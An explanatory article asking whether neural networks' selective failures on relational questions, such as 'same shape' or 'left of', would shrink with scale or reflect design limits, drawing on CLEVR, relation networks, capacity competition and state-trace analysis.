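# Scale or structure: would a larger model fix a selective failure on relational properties, and how can one test it?

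## The question: models that read attributes but miss relations

Neural networks that answer questions about images or text rarely do equally well on every kind of question. For a decade, some models have correctly named the colour or shape of each object in a picture but made mistakes when asked about two objects together, such as whether they have the same shape or which is further left. The model may be too small, in which case a larger one of the same design should do better. Or the design may give it no good way to represent the relation, in which case a larger model will make the same mistake.

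Current models still show the pattern. Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, put 670 questions about photographs to eight vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. Each question asked whether two things had the same colour or material. The models gave 1,679 wrong answers. In 66.3% of those cases, the same model gave descriptions that implied the right answer when asked about each thing separately. One model called a frisbee white and a dress red, but said their colours did not differ. These models were fairly small, but frontier models also make mistakes on relations. *CueClash* (2026) reports that they were 76 to 86% accurate on relations in three-dimensional scenes, such as whether two objects touch, though they were set to a low level of reasoning effort.

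### Terms, on one small scene

Suppose a picture shows a red circle on the left, a blue square in the middle, and a green circle on the right.

An *attribute* is a property that one can read from a single object, such as the square's blue color. A *relational property* depends on two or more objects together. One example is the red circle being left of the square. Another is the two circles having the same shape, even though shape by itself is an attribute. *Arity* is the number of objects one must consider jointly to settle a relation. "Left of" has arity two, while "between" has arity three because no pair of objects settles whether the square lies between the circles. Counting the objects that match the green circle's shape still has arity two, because one can check each pair separately and add up the results. Benchmarks tend to list "which object is closest to the green one?" under pairs,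 although finding the closest object means comparing two distances, which involves a third object.

*Binding* means keeping track of which attribute or role belongs to which object. Without it, a model could register red, blue, green, two circles and a square, but could not tell whether the red object was a circle. Binding failures can look like relational ones, because a model that has mixed up which object is red will misjudge whether the red one is on the left, however well it compares positions. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) treats tying "yellow" to "circle" and judging that A is left of B as probably distinct problems that need different mechanisms.

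A test usually scores several kinds of property or question separately. Each kind, such as colour, shape, count or relative position, is a *field*. A model has a *selective weakness* if it does badly on some fields and well on the others once scores are corrected for guessing and difficulty. If it does about equally badly on all of them, the weakness is *uniform*.

### What "larger" can mean

People who say that a larger model would fix a problem may have any of four quantities in mind. The usual one is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and this is what *scale* means when used without qualification. Even a parameter count can be ambiguous. *When Does Bigger Help?* (2026) compares models that use all their parameters on every input with "mixture of experts" models that use only some of them, including one with 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active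 at a time. That model is larger than an ordinary 27-billion-parameter model if you count all its parameters, but smaller if you count only the active ones.

A developer can also increase the training data or the training compute, which is the total calculation used in training. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of data, but it also grows when the same model trains for longer on the same examples. Finally, a developer can increase the compute used at answering time by letting the finished model write out intermediate steps before it commits to an answer.

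Model size and step-by-step thinking can have separate effects on the same task. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two sample scenes of coloured shapes that shared a pattern, such as small-large-small, and gave both the same nonsense name. The model then had to choose which of two new scenes the name applied to: one with the same pattern in new objects, or one that reused the old objects but broke the pattern. In Google's Gemma-4 family, the share of pattern-based choices rose from 26.3% in the smallest model to 100% in the largest, with 31 billion parameters. But Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 43% to 100% when the researchers told it to think step by step, with no change in its size. Neither choice is wrong, so these figures measure a preference for relations, not accuracy. More thinking does not always help. Wu and Latecki found that Qwen3.5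 scored 3.1 points lower on their same-or-different questions in its thinking mode than when it answered directly.

### Two benchmarks that keep relations apart

*A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017) is the founding example and framed the later argument, though its networks are tiny by present standards. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues set out to show that ordinary networks fail on relations because they lack the right structure. To do this, they used two tests that score relational questions separately.

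*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset for diagnosing where question-answering systems go wrong. It contains 100,000 computer-rendered images, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours, and about a million machine-generated questions. Each question has a small program of elementary steps, such as selecting the cubes, finding what is left of an object, or counting, that gives the correct answer when run on a description of the scene. The program's last step determines the question's type. The program for "What color is the sphere?" ends by querying an attribute, while the program for "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?" ends by comparing two attributes.

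The separation between attribute and relation queries is imperfect. "What color is the thing right of the red sphere?" counts as an attribute query, although finding the thing takes a spatial relation. Johnson and colleagues showed that a model can ignore some of these relations and still find the right object. If only one purple cube stands in the front half of the picture, a model can find "the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere" without looking for the sphere. A good score on attribute queries is therefore weaker evidence that a model can handle relations than the wording of the queries suggests.

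Santoro and colleagues built a second, plainer test, Sort-of-CLEVR, to separate relational questions cleanly from non-relational ones. Each image is flat and holds six objects, all squares or circles, each in a different colour so that the colour identifies the object. The questions are encoded as strings of eleven binary digits, which removes language as a source of error. Ten questions per image are non-relational and ask for a given object's shape, whether it is in the left or right half of the image, or whether it is in the top or bottom half. The other ten are relational and ask for the shape of the object closest to a given object, the shape of the one furthest from it, or how many objects share its shape.

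### The relation network

Their proposed remedy was a component they named the relation network. In its simplest form it computes

RN(O) = f( Σᵢ,ⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) )

O is the set of objects, each represented by a list of numbers, oᵢ. The function g is a small neural network that takes two objects and returns a list of numbers representing how they are related. The model applies the same g to every ordered pair and adds up the results (Σ), so the order in which the objects arrive makes no difference. Another small network, f, turns the total into an answer. For question answering, g also receives an encoding of the question, because the question determines which relation matters.

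Suppose the question about the three-object scene is how many other objects share the green circle's shape. g could learn to return 1 when its first input is the green circle and its second is a different object of the same shape, and 0 otherwise. Of the nine ordered pairs, only (green circle, red circle) yields 1, so the sum is 1 and f only has to output it as the answer.

When the input is an image, the network is not given a list of objects. Santoro and colleagues passed each CLEVR image through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and treated each cell of the resulting grid as an "object", with its coordinates attached. Each layer halves the width of the 128-pixel image, which leaves a grid of 8 by 8 cells and therefore 4,096 ordered pairs. A cell might contain a sphere, part of one, or only background, and the network has to learn to handle these differences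 during training.

The comparison model replaced this component with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic network that takes in all the objects at once and has separate weights for each input slot. What it learns about comparing slots 1 and 2 is stored in the weights for those slots and doesn't help it compare slots 3 and 5. To judge "same shape" wherever the two objects fall among n slots, it must learn the same comparison separately for each of the n² pairs of slots, using only the training examples that put the relevant objects there. The relation network learns the comparison once but has to run g on all n² pairs.

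This argument is about how large an MLP must be and how many examples it needs. With enough of both, an MLP could in principle hold all the copies, so the argument doesn't prove that some design cannot compute a relation at any size. Experiments do support the piecemeal picture, though. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained convolutional networks on one set of images labelled in two ways: by whether two patterns lay side by side or one above the other, and by whether they were identical. The networks learned the arrangement task almost at once in every run. Identity became harder to learn as the images grew, and with images more than 60 pixels wide, over half the runs never rose above chance. Enlarging the patterns themselves, which multiplies the number of possible patterns, did not make identity harder to learn. This is roughly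 what one would expect of a network that stores a template for each arrangement of two items and has no general rule for sameness.

### The scores, and a complication

On CLEVR the main rival was a stacked-attention model, which weights the regions of an image by their relevance to the question, in more than one round. These are the accuracies that Santoro and colleagues reported, in per cent:

| | Querying an attribute | Comparing attributes |
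|---|---|---|
| Guessing from the question type | 36.0 | 51.3 |
| Stacked attention, as first published | 85.3 | 52.3 |
| Stacked attention, tuned and trained end to end | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| Relation network | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Humans | 95.0 | 96.0 |

As first published, the stacked-attention model beat guessing by 49 points on querying an attribute but by only one point on comparing two attributes. Johnson and colleagues suggested that the model could not attend to two objects at once. The relation network nearly closed the gap.

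Results on Sort-of-CLEVR showed the same pattern. The convolutional network with a relation network on top scored above 94% on both relational and non-relational questions. With an MLP on top instead, it reached that level only on the non-relational questions and scored 63% on the relational ones. On "closest" and "furthest" questions it scored 52.3%, close to chance because every answer is "square" or "circle". The MLP version had more parameters, because its first layer connected to the whole image encoding at once, so a shortage of parameters relative to the relation network cannot explain its failure. A much larger MLP might still have caught up, but Santoro and colleagues did not report trying one.

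The table's third row complicates this picture. The original stacked-attention model used fixed image features that another network had learned by classifying photographs. When Santoro and colleagues built their own version, tuned its settings and trained all of it on CLEVR, its accuracy at comparing attributes rose by 23 points, which closed about half the gap to the relation network. Since the kind of attention was the same, much of what had looked like a limit of the design came from how the model was trained.

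The relation network was sufficient for CLEVR, but success did not require a component for comparing pairs. Within months, *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) reached 99.1% on both querying and comparing with a general-purpose network in which the question only rescales and shifts the image features at several stages.

A recent rerun did not reproduce the plain network's selective failure of 2017. In *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) trained several designs on Sort-of-CLEVR and added questions about relations among three objects, such as how many objects form an obtuse triangle with two named ones. Their relation network, with 0.44 million parameters, scored 99.9% on attributes, 97.2% on pairs and 76.7% on triples. The plain network had about fourteen times as many parameters (6.11 million) but scored 71.7%, 73.0% and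 54.3%. It may have been weak on attributes this time because its layers after the image encoder were only 256 units wide, against as many as 2,000 in the original, or because the training settings differed. Triples were hardest for every design that had mastered the attributes, including a small Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), which scored 82.9% on them.

General-purpose models are now close to solving CLEVR. Seven of the eight models that Wu and Latecki tested average 94.8% on its attribute comparisons. All eight average 72.4% on comparison questions about real photographs.

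### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that the failure *shrinks with scale*. On this view, a small model's limited capacity goes first to what is common and simple, and relations come last. If the model gets more parameters with the same design, the weak fields should catch up. The rise within the Gemma-4 family is the kind of result this hypothesis predicts.

The rival hypothesis is that the failure persists in larger models because of a representational limit, meaning a limit on what the design can encode or compute. Adding parameters without changing the design would leave that limit in place. *SpatiaLab* (2026) leans toward this view. It reports that the same spatial errors often appeared in large proprietary systems and small open ones, and interprets this as a sign of structural weakness. That inference is somewhat hasty, since models trained on similar data could share errors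 for that reason alone.

Many cases fall in between. The error rate may fall as models grow, then level off above zero. Wu and Latecki found that a model with 32 billion parameters wrongly answered 40.5% of questions about pairs of cropped objects, against 47.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, but two sizes are too few to tell whether the error rate would level off or keep falling slowly. Greater size can also help in one way and hurt in another. In the experiments of Ricci and colleagues, larger networks judged sameness more accurately when they learned it at all, but they failed to start learning in more of their training runs, and the task still got harder as image size increased.

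Sometimes changing the training is enough, with the same architecture and size, as with stacked attention. Several studies had suggested that convolutional networks could hardly learn "same" and "different" in a way that generalizes to new kinds of image. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) showed that they can with meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it learns new ones well. The answer may also depend on arity, the number of items a relation connects, since larger models in a family could succeed on pairs and still fail on triples.

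## What uniform and selective weakness each predict

A model's pattern of scores doesn't reliably show whether its failure comes from scale or structure. When a model does well on attributes and badly on relations, people often infer that it must have some fault other than its size, because a model that was simply too small might be expected to do badly at everything. But a capacity shortage can affect some abilities more than others, and a structural fault can affect all of them. The inference also requires a real selective weakness, and scoring alone can make a weakness look selective.

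### Is the weakness really selective?

Fields differ in how often a guess turns out right. Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, with probability c of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)c, which rearranges to

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Corrected for guessing, an accuracy of 75% on two-way questions becomes (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5, and an accuracy of 56.25% on eight-way questions becomes (0.5625 − 0.125)/0.875 = 0.5. The raw scores differ by almost 19 points, but the model can answer half the questions in each field without guessing.

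The correction can also widen a gap. On CLEVR, the stacked-attention model that Santoro and colleagues tuned scored only seven points lower on comparing attributes than on querying them. But comparisons are easier to guess, and the corrected scores are 0.49 for comparing and 0.73 for querying, so the model was still much weaker on comparisons.

Setting c to one divided by the number of options is right only if the correct answers are evenly spread among them. A safer choice is the accuracy of a system given the questions but not the images, since it can exploit any answer that is more common than the others. The formula also assumes that a model either can identify the answer or guesses among all the options. A model that can rule out six of eight colours and guesses between the other two will be right half the time, but with c = 1/8 the formula counts this as identifying 43% of the answers.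 Both problems make small differences between corrected scores unreliable.

Exact match creates a different kind of false gap. Suppose one field asks for the colour of a single object and another asks for six objects in order from left to right. If the model gets each part right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it scores 90% on colour but only 0.9⁶ = 53% on order. If a larger model gets each part right 99% of the time, it scores 94% on order. At the smaller size there seems to be a selective weakness on relations, and at the larger size it has almost gone, although the model was equally good at the parts of both fields all along. (Without independence, the 53% could be anything from 40%, if no two errors ever fall on the same picture, to 90%, if they always come together.)

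This effect is central to a long dispute about scale. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called abilities "emergent" if they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the sudden jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability of about p^L. For long answers, this stays near zero as p increases, then rises steeply as p approaches 1. On multiplication and addition problems, the GPT-3 family seemed to improve abruptly when the researchers required every digit to be right, but smoothly when they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that annotators had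 listed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading.

Giving partial credit has problems too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to smooth scores for multiple-choice questions, such as the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth. On four-way questions, a model that always gives the first option full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that spreads its confidence evenly gets a much better score, 0.75, though neither has learned anything about which answer is right.

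For relations, what counts as a "part" matters a lot. If a model lists six objects from left to right but puts the rightmost one first, all six positions are wrong, yet it has ordered 10 of the 15 pairs correctly. It is best to report exact match alongside accuracy on single pairs.

Ceilings distort comparisons in the other direction. A model family that goes from 97% to 99% on colour has removed two thirds of its errors but gained two points. If it goes from 60% to 80% on relations, it has removed half of its errors but gained twenty points, so relations seem to benefit more from size. Harder colour questions would help, as would a scale that stretches out the differences near 0 and 100%. At the low end, a short test can make a weak ability look like none at all. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

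Relational questions may also be harder simply because they require more readings. Suppose a model names an object's colour correctly 90% of the time, spreads its errors evenly over seven other colours, and compares its two readings perfectly. It will be right 81% of the time when two objects have the same colour, and 97% of the time when the colours differ, because misreadings rarely make different colours match. With equal numbers of both cases, it scores 89%. After correcting for guessing, the scores are 0.78 for comparison and 0.89 for naming, a gap of about a tenth even though the model has no relational weakness. Finding a real weakness therefore requires comparing the relational score with the score expected from the model's own readings. Wu and Latecki did this when they asked their models about each thing separately.

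Finally, fields can differ in how often they appear in training. A scene with ten objects has ten colours but ninety ordered pairs of objects, and a caption will mention only a few of those pairs. Any one relation could easily be much rarer in the training data than any one colour. This is hard to measure because the same relation can be worded in many ways. Rarity can cause a real weakness, whereas the other distortions only make the score misleading.

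### The argument from selectivity

Once a gap has survived these checks, the common argument runs as follows:

1. Too little capacity would lower all fields alike.
2. Only the relational field is low.
3. So capacity is not the cause.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The checks above concern premise 2, which a good benchmark can often establish. Premise 1 is the weak point, because it assumes that too little capacity weakens every skill at once. Training distributes capacity unevenly, favouring whatever reduces the model's average error most, so a skill that comes up rarely or needs a lot of capacity may get none.

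### Capacity competition

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a simple account of how this could work. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of discrete pieces, called quanta, such as facts or basic skills, each of which the network either has or lacks. The network learns the most frequently useful pieces first. If each piece takes C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for roughly the first N/C pieces.

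Suppose each piece takes 1,000 parameters, eight colour-naming skills come first, and "same shape" is twelfth. A network with 10,000 parameters will name all the colours but fail completely at judging sameness, which is the profile that premise 1 rules out. A network of the same design with 12,000 parameters will do both tasks.

The model also explains why average performance can improve smoothly while single skills appear suddenly: the average combines a great many of these sudden gains. If the k-th piece is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), the gap between the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and its minimum shrinks in proportion to N^−α.

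Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 small tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones, and extra input bits indicated which three to use. The tasks were equally complex, but some were much more common than others. Networks with a single hidden layer learned more of the tasks as the layer grew from 10 to 500 units, roughly in order of frequency, and each task had a rough size below which networks did not learn it. All 500 tasks have arity three, because knowing only two of the three bits is not enough to determine whether the number of ones is odd. The small networks failed on some relations and not on others purely because of frequency.

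It is less clear that large language models learn in discrete pieces. Across models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, Michaud and colleagues found that prediction improved at one particular size for some words, but at several sizes for most. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the model predicts the effect of parameters accurately but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. However, the objection to premise 1 doesn't depend on discreteness, only on skills competing for room.

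Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied that competition directly. They begin with a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D units of training data:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves A/N^α. With α at about 0.46, an estimate from earlier work on language models, that term is 2.9 times larger for a model with a tenth of the parameters. If a large model's total loss is already below L₀ + A/N^α for the small model, no amount of extra data will let the small model match it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not hold for unlimited data. It also predicts only average loss, not which skills the small model will lack.

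To find out, they built a mixture of artificial tasks. Each task asked a network to recover certain features of its input, and all the tasks shared one encoder that had room for only N features. Huang and colleagues proved that the best such encoder keeps the N features with the greatest utility, where

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature within the task

For example, suppose an attribute task makes up 80% of training and has three features with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.25, giving them utilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. A relational task makes up the other 20% and has three features of strength 0.6, each with a utility of 0.12. An encoder with room for three features will keep the three attribute features and none of the relational ones. An encoder with room for six will solve both tasks. The smaller encoder drops the relational features partly because the relational task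 is rare and partly because it is complex, in the sense that its signal is spread over several features, each with low utility.

Trained networks followed this rule closely on a mixture of 32 tasks. Tasks that did not fit stayed unlearned even when Huang and colleagues trained for a million steps instead of 100,000. When they also varied the tasks' complexity, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, and the networks could learn a rarer, simpler task before a more common, complex one. The small networks could learn each task by itself, but they failed on the rare ones in the mixture because the common tasks had used up their capacity.

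The researchers then looked at how this happens during training. Each batch of examples changes the parameters to reduce the error on that batch. In a small network, common tasks always have some error left to reduce, so they keep changing the parameters. When a rare example appears, the network makes a little progress on it, but the following batches of common examples undo that progress before the next rare one appears. A larger network can learn the common tasks almost completely, so their updates become small and progress on the rare task can build up. To check this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps and then showed many examples at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something each time and then lost it, while wide networks retained it.

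To test the idea, they trained five language models, with about 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks. They gave a hundred unrelated words hidden values from 0 to 99, a different value for each word. One task was to indicate whether the first of two words had the lower value, and the other was to add the two values, starting again from zero after 99, and give the word for the result. The frequency of the examples ranged from about a thousand in every batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and could do them on pairs of words that they had not seen together in training. Training on ordinary text interfered noticeably with the neurons relevant to the comparison task in a 20-million-parameter model, but hardly at all in a model with a billion parameters.

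Both tasks are relational, since neither word alone determines the answer. A small model can therefore fail on a relation that a larger model of the same design learns from the same data, so premise 1 is false as a general rule. But Huang and colleagues did not include an equally common attribute task, and in the language models they varied only frequency, not complexity, so their results don't show that relations need more capacity than equally common attributes. Anyone who explains a particular relational failure by capacity competition still has to show that the relation was rarer or more complex than the attributes the model got right.

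This explanation can be tested without a larger model. If common skills are crowding out a relation, adding more examples of that relation to the training data should improve a same-sized model's performance on it, though performance on other fields may drop somewhat. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be more efficient than using a larger model.

### Uniform weakness can be structural

Uniform weakness doesn't prove that a model is too small. Suppose a system first shrinks every photograph to 64 pixels across, so that a distant cup and spoon become smudges of three or four pixels. The system will do poorly at naming their colours, identifying their shapes, counting them and telling which is nearer. If two different photographs shrink to the same 64-pixel image, the later parts of the system receive the same input for both and must give the same answer, however many parameters those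 parts have.

The same kind of fault could also cause a selective weakness. An encoder that kept colours but discarded positions would do well on attributes and badly on "left of". Whether the weakness is selective or uniform depends on which information the design loses and whether one field or all of them need it.

The plain network that Willems and colleagues trained on Sort-of-CLEVR was about equally poor on attributes and pairs, although it was far larger than the relation network that nearly solved both. One should therefore be cautious about inferring from uniform weakness that a model is too small.

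### The same argument about brains

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they study people whose brain injuries have damaged some abilities and spared others. They want to know whether the damaged and spared abilities rely on separate systems. They call damage to one ability but not another a single dissociation. A model that identifies attributes but not relations shows the same pattern.

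Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, recounts the psychologist Karl Lashley's early warning that a general loss of brain tissue can cause a selective weakness. In Lashley's experiments, rats that lost more than 15% of their cortex, from any part, had serious trouble running a complex maze, but they could still run a simple one with as much as 50% destroyed. Tim Shallice later named this problem the "resource artefact", because a single damaged system may have enough resources left for an easy task but not for a demanding one.

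In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a double dissociation. For example, one patient can recognize things by touch but not by sight, and another, with damage elsewhere, has the opposite problem. One task being harder than the other can't explain both failures. Teuber thought this would be conclusive, but Davies argues that it supports separate systems only as the best explanation, and that other explanations have to be ruled out case by case.

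For neural networks, the counterpart would be one model that recognises attributes well and relations badly, and another that does the reverse. The reverse is hard to find for some relations. For example, a model cannot reliably judge whether two objects have the same colour if it cannot detect their colours. Davies describes a similar hierarchy in memory research, where one theory held that long-term memory requires everything that short-term memory requires and more. In such a hierarchy, the more demanding task can fail on its own, but it also fails whenever the less demanding one does. "Left of" is a better relation for finding the reverse, since a model could judge positions correctly while confusing shades of blue.

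The comparison with brain damage is limited because neuropsychologists usually assume that an injury removes components and leaves the rest working as before, whereas a small network learns everything from scratch with less capacity. The competition that Huang and colleagues describe takes place during that learning. Deleting parts of a trained network is closer to an injury, but it is weak evidence of what a smaller network would have learned.

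### Plotting one field against the other

State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, avoids many of these difficulties. It plots performance on one task against performance on another, with one point for each condition. Here each point is a model, with attribute accuracy on the horizontal axis and relational accuracy on the vertical axis, so model size is on neither axis.

Suppose a single factor, such as overall capability, determines both scores, and more of it never lowers either. Then all the points must lie on one curve that never goes down, whatever its shape. If one model does better than another on attributes but worse on relations, and the difference is real, no such factor can account for both scores.

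This invented example compares two designs at four sizes. Each cell gives attribute accuracy, then relational accuracy, in per cent. Design B has two possible sets of results.

| Parameters | Design A | Design B, on A's curve | Design B, off A's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 70 / 52 | 75 / 55 | 75 / 68 |
| 30 million | 80 / 58 | 85 / 64 | 85 / 80 |
| 100 million | 90 / 70 | 92 / 74 | 92 / 88 |
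| 300 million | 95 / 80 | 97 / 86 | 97 / 94 |

In the "on A's curve" column, design B is more accurate than design A on relations at every size. But ordering all eight models by attribute accuracy also puts their relational accuracies in order: 52, 55, 58, 64, 70, 74, 80, 86. Design B is more accurate overall with the same number of parameters and has no special advantage on relations. A single factor could explain all eight models' results, even though both designs are much weaker on relations than on attributes.

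In the "off A's curve" column, the smallest B model scores lower than the 30-million-parameter A model on attributes (75% against 80%) but higher on relations (68% against 58%), so something about design B must help relations in particular. The two scores rise together between some models and move in opposite directions between others, a pattern that John Dunn and Kim Kirsner called a reversed association in 1988. Kadlec and van Rooij describe it as a stronger version of double dissociation, sufficient to infer that at least two processes are involved.

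The method uses only the order of the scores, so ceilings don't distort its result, as Prince, Hawkins and colleagues emphasize in *An R package for state-trace analysis*. For the same reason, the result doesn't change if one corrects for guessing or raises every relational score to the sixth power, as exact match does in the simple case with independent errors. But the order can be hard to establish. With 400 questions per field, the difference between attribute scores of 75% and 80% is only 1.7 standard errors, so it could well be due to chance. With 2,000 questions per field, the same difference is 3.8 standard errors.

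Neither outcome settles the question of scale by itself. If both designs have the same limit, their shared curve may level off, with relation scores staying at 60% while attribute scores rise to 99%. Testing whether a weak field levels off requires fitting an error floor. A shared curve also means little if only one design was tested, because models from one family will always fall on a single curve if both their scores improve with size.

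Models with the same design can still produce two curves. Huang and colleagues plotted the loss on their comparison task against the loss on ordinary text during training, for models of different sizes that shared a design and a training set. When the task was fairly common, all sizes followed roughly the same path. When it appeared about once per batch, the smaller models left that path one after another and levelled off, while the larger ones continued. State-trace analysis can therefore show that more than one factor is at work, but researchers need a further experiment to find out whether the extra factor is the design, the data or the size.

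### Measuring the distance from the curve

Machine-learning researchers have developed a similar method for a different problem. Image classifiers usually do worse on new photographs than on the test set that came with their training data. When a change to a classifier improves its accuracy on the new photographs, it may have made the classifier more robust, or just better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two by fitting a line to the accuracies of 78 standard models on both tests. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that line:

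effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy that the line predicts from the standard test

One can do the same with relational and attribute accuracy. In the example above, design A's curve predicts about 55% on relations for a model with 75% on attributes. The smallest B model matches this prediction if it scores 55% and exceeds it by 13 points if it scores 68%. Unlike state-trace analysis, this method gives the size of the advantage, but it depends on fitting the right curve.

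Taori and colleagues found that most methods for making classifiers robust left them close to the line. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, though it did not always work. They also warn that a model can rise above the line while becoming less accurate. Classifiers trained to withstand deliberately misleading images were on average 6.7 points above the line on one video test, but comparable models without that training were more accurate on it. A new design for relations should therefore improve relational accuracy itself, not only its distance from the curve.

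*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 models. On one pair of image tests, changing model size, training time or the amount of training data almost always moved models along the same line. For wildlife photographs, models first trained on a different, larger collection of images followed a separate line. For tissue samples from different hospitals, there was no line. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on a new one. These results show that size often moves two scores together, but that one has to check this for each pair of tests. They are not evidence about attributes and relations, because the tests compare the same task on different images.

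The choice of test questions can also bend the curve. One test that Taori and colleagues used contained only photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, and among more accurate models, scores rose steeply with accuracy. A benchmark containing only relational questions that an existing model failed would produce the same bend, which could make relational ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain size.

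Because both hypotheses allow both selective and uniform weakness, a single model's profile does little to separate them. Changes in size, data and design are more informative:

| Pattern | If the failure shrinks with scale | If a representational limit causes it |
|---|---|---|
| One model is weak only on relations | Expected if relations were rarer or more complex in training | Expected if the design loses something that only relations need |
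| One model is about equally weak on all fields | Expected if the model has too little room for any of them | Expected if the design loses detail that every field needs |
| Same design, more parameters | The weak fields catch up, the more common and simpler ones first | The weak fields stay weak, or their errors level off above zero |
| Same size, more relational examples in training | Relations improve, perhaps at some cost to other fields | Relations improve little on unfamiliar cases |
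| Two designs share one curve | Expected; one design may simply make better use of its parameters | Possible if both designs have the same limit, and the curve then flattens |
| Two designs follow separate curves | Possible if size or training data affects the fields differently | Expected if only one of the designs has the limit |

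## What a representational limit is

People call a failure "structural" both when a model's design cannot compute the required function and when the model could have learned the skill but didn't. Extra parameters help with some of these failures and not with others, so a test for a representational limit needs a stricter definition.

Take a design to be a rule for building a network at any size. For a given task, let e*(N) be the lowest error that a network of this design with N parameters could reach if someone chose the best possible value for every parameter. The design has a *representational limit* on the task if e*(N) stays above some positive number however large N becomes, even though the input contains the answer. The error of an actual model then splits into two parts:

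error after training = e*(N) + what training failed to achieve

Only the first part depends on the design alone. The second part can make errors level off above zero as models grow, even if e*(N) falls to zero.

Some limits apply to every possible model, so they cannot explain a selective weakness. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats a classical argument that for any list of computable language models, one can define a set of correct answers on which each model makes a mistake. This argument applies equally to colours and relations, so it doesn't explain why a model gets the colours right and the relations wrong.

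### Four failures that people call structural

In the simplest case, the function is *inexpressible*, meaning that no network of that design can compute it, however many parameters it has. The system that shrinks every photograph to 64 pixels has this kind of limit.

Other functions are expressible but *require too many parameters*. Suppose a network can judge a scene only by storing a template for it, and each position in the scene can hold one of 24 kinds of object. Two positions require 24² = 576 templates, and ten require about 63 trillion. Adding parameters helps with small scenes, and in principle with all of them, but nobody could build a network large enough for ten positions.

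Training can also fail to find a solution that a model of practical size could represent. This was partly the case for the stacked-attention model on CLEVR, which improved greatly with better training. More parameters sometimes make a solution easier to find, but not reliably, as Ricci and colleagues found with larger networks.

Finally, the relation may be *unrewarded*. Suppose a model learns to pick the right caption for a picture from a batch of captions, and only one caption in the batch mentions red, blue, a cube and a sphere. Spotting those four words is enough to pick it, so training doesn't reward learning which colour goes with which shape, whatever the model's size. A batch that also contained the caption with the colours swapped would help.

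Strictly, only a function that the design cannot express at any size meets the definition above. A function that would need an impractically large model meets it for practical purposes. Skills that training fails to find or does not reward are not representational limits, but their absence can be just as persistent across model sizes, so a lack of improvement in a scaling study does not prove that the design is at fault.

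### A limit that one can prove by hand

Suppose a design gives each attribute a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and represents a scene as the sum of the vectors of all the attributes in it. Two scenes then get these codes:

red cube, blue sphere: red + cube + blue + sphere

blue cube, red sphere: blue + cube + red + sphere

The codes are identical because the order of addition makes no difference, however many entries the vectors have. Every later stage therefore receives the same input for both scenes. If the scenes are equally common, no system that uses this code can do better than chance (50%) on them when asked whether the cube is red, which is a test of binding. The same system can still get a perfect attribute score by reporting that the scene contains something red and a cube.

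Multiplying each object's colour and shape numbers before adding the results distinguishes the two scenes. Let red be 1, blue 2, cube 1 and sphere 3. Addition alone gives 7 for both scenes. With multiplication, the red cube and blue sphere give 1×1 + 2×3 = 7, while the blue cube and red sphere give 2×1 + 1×3 = 5. The two totals differ by (red − blue) × (cube − sphere), which is nonzero when the two colours have different numbers and the two shapes do too.

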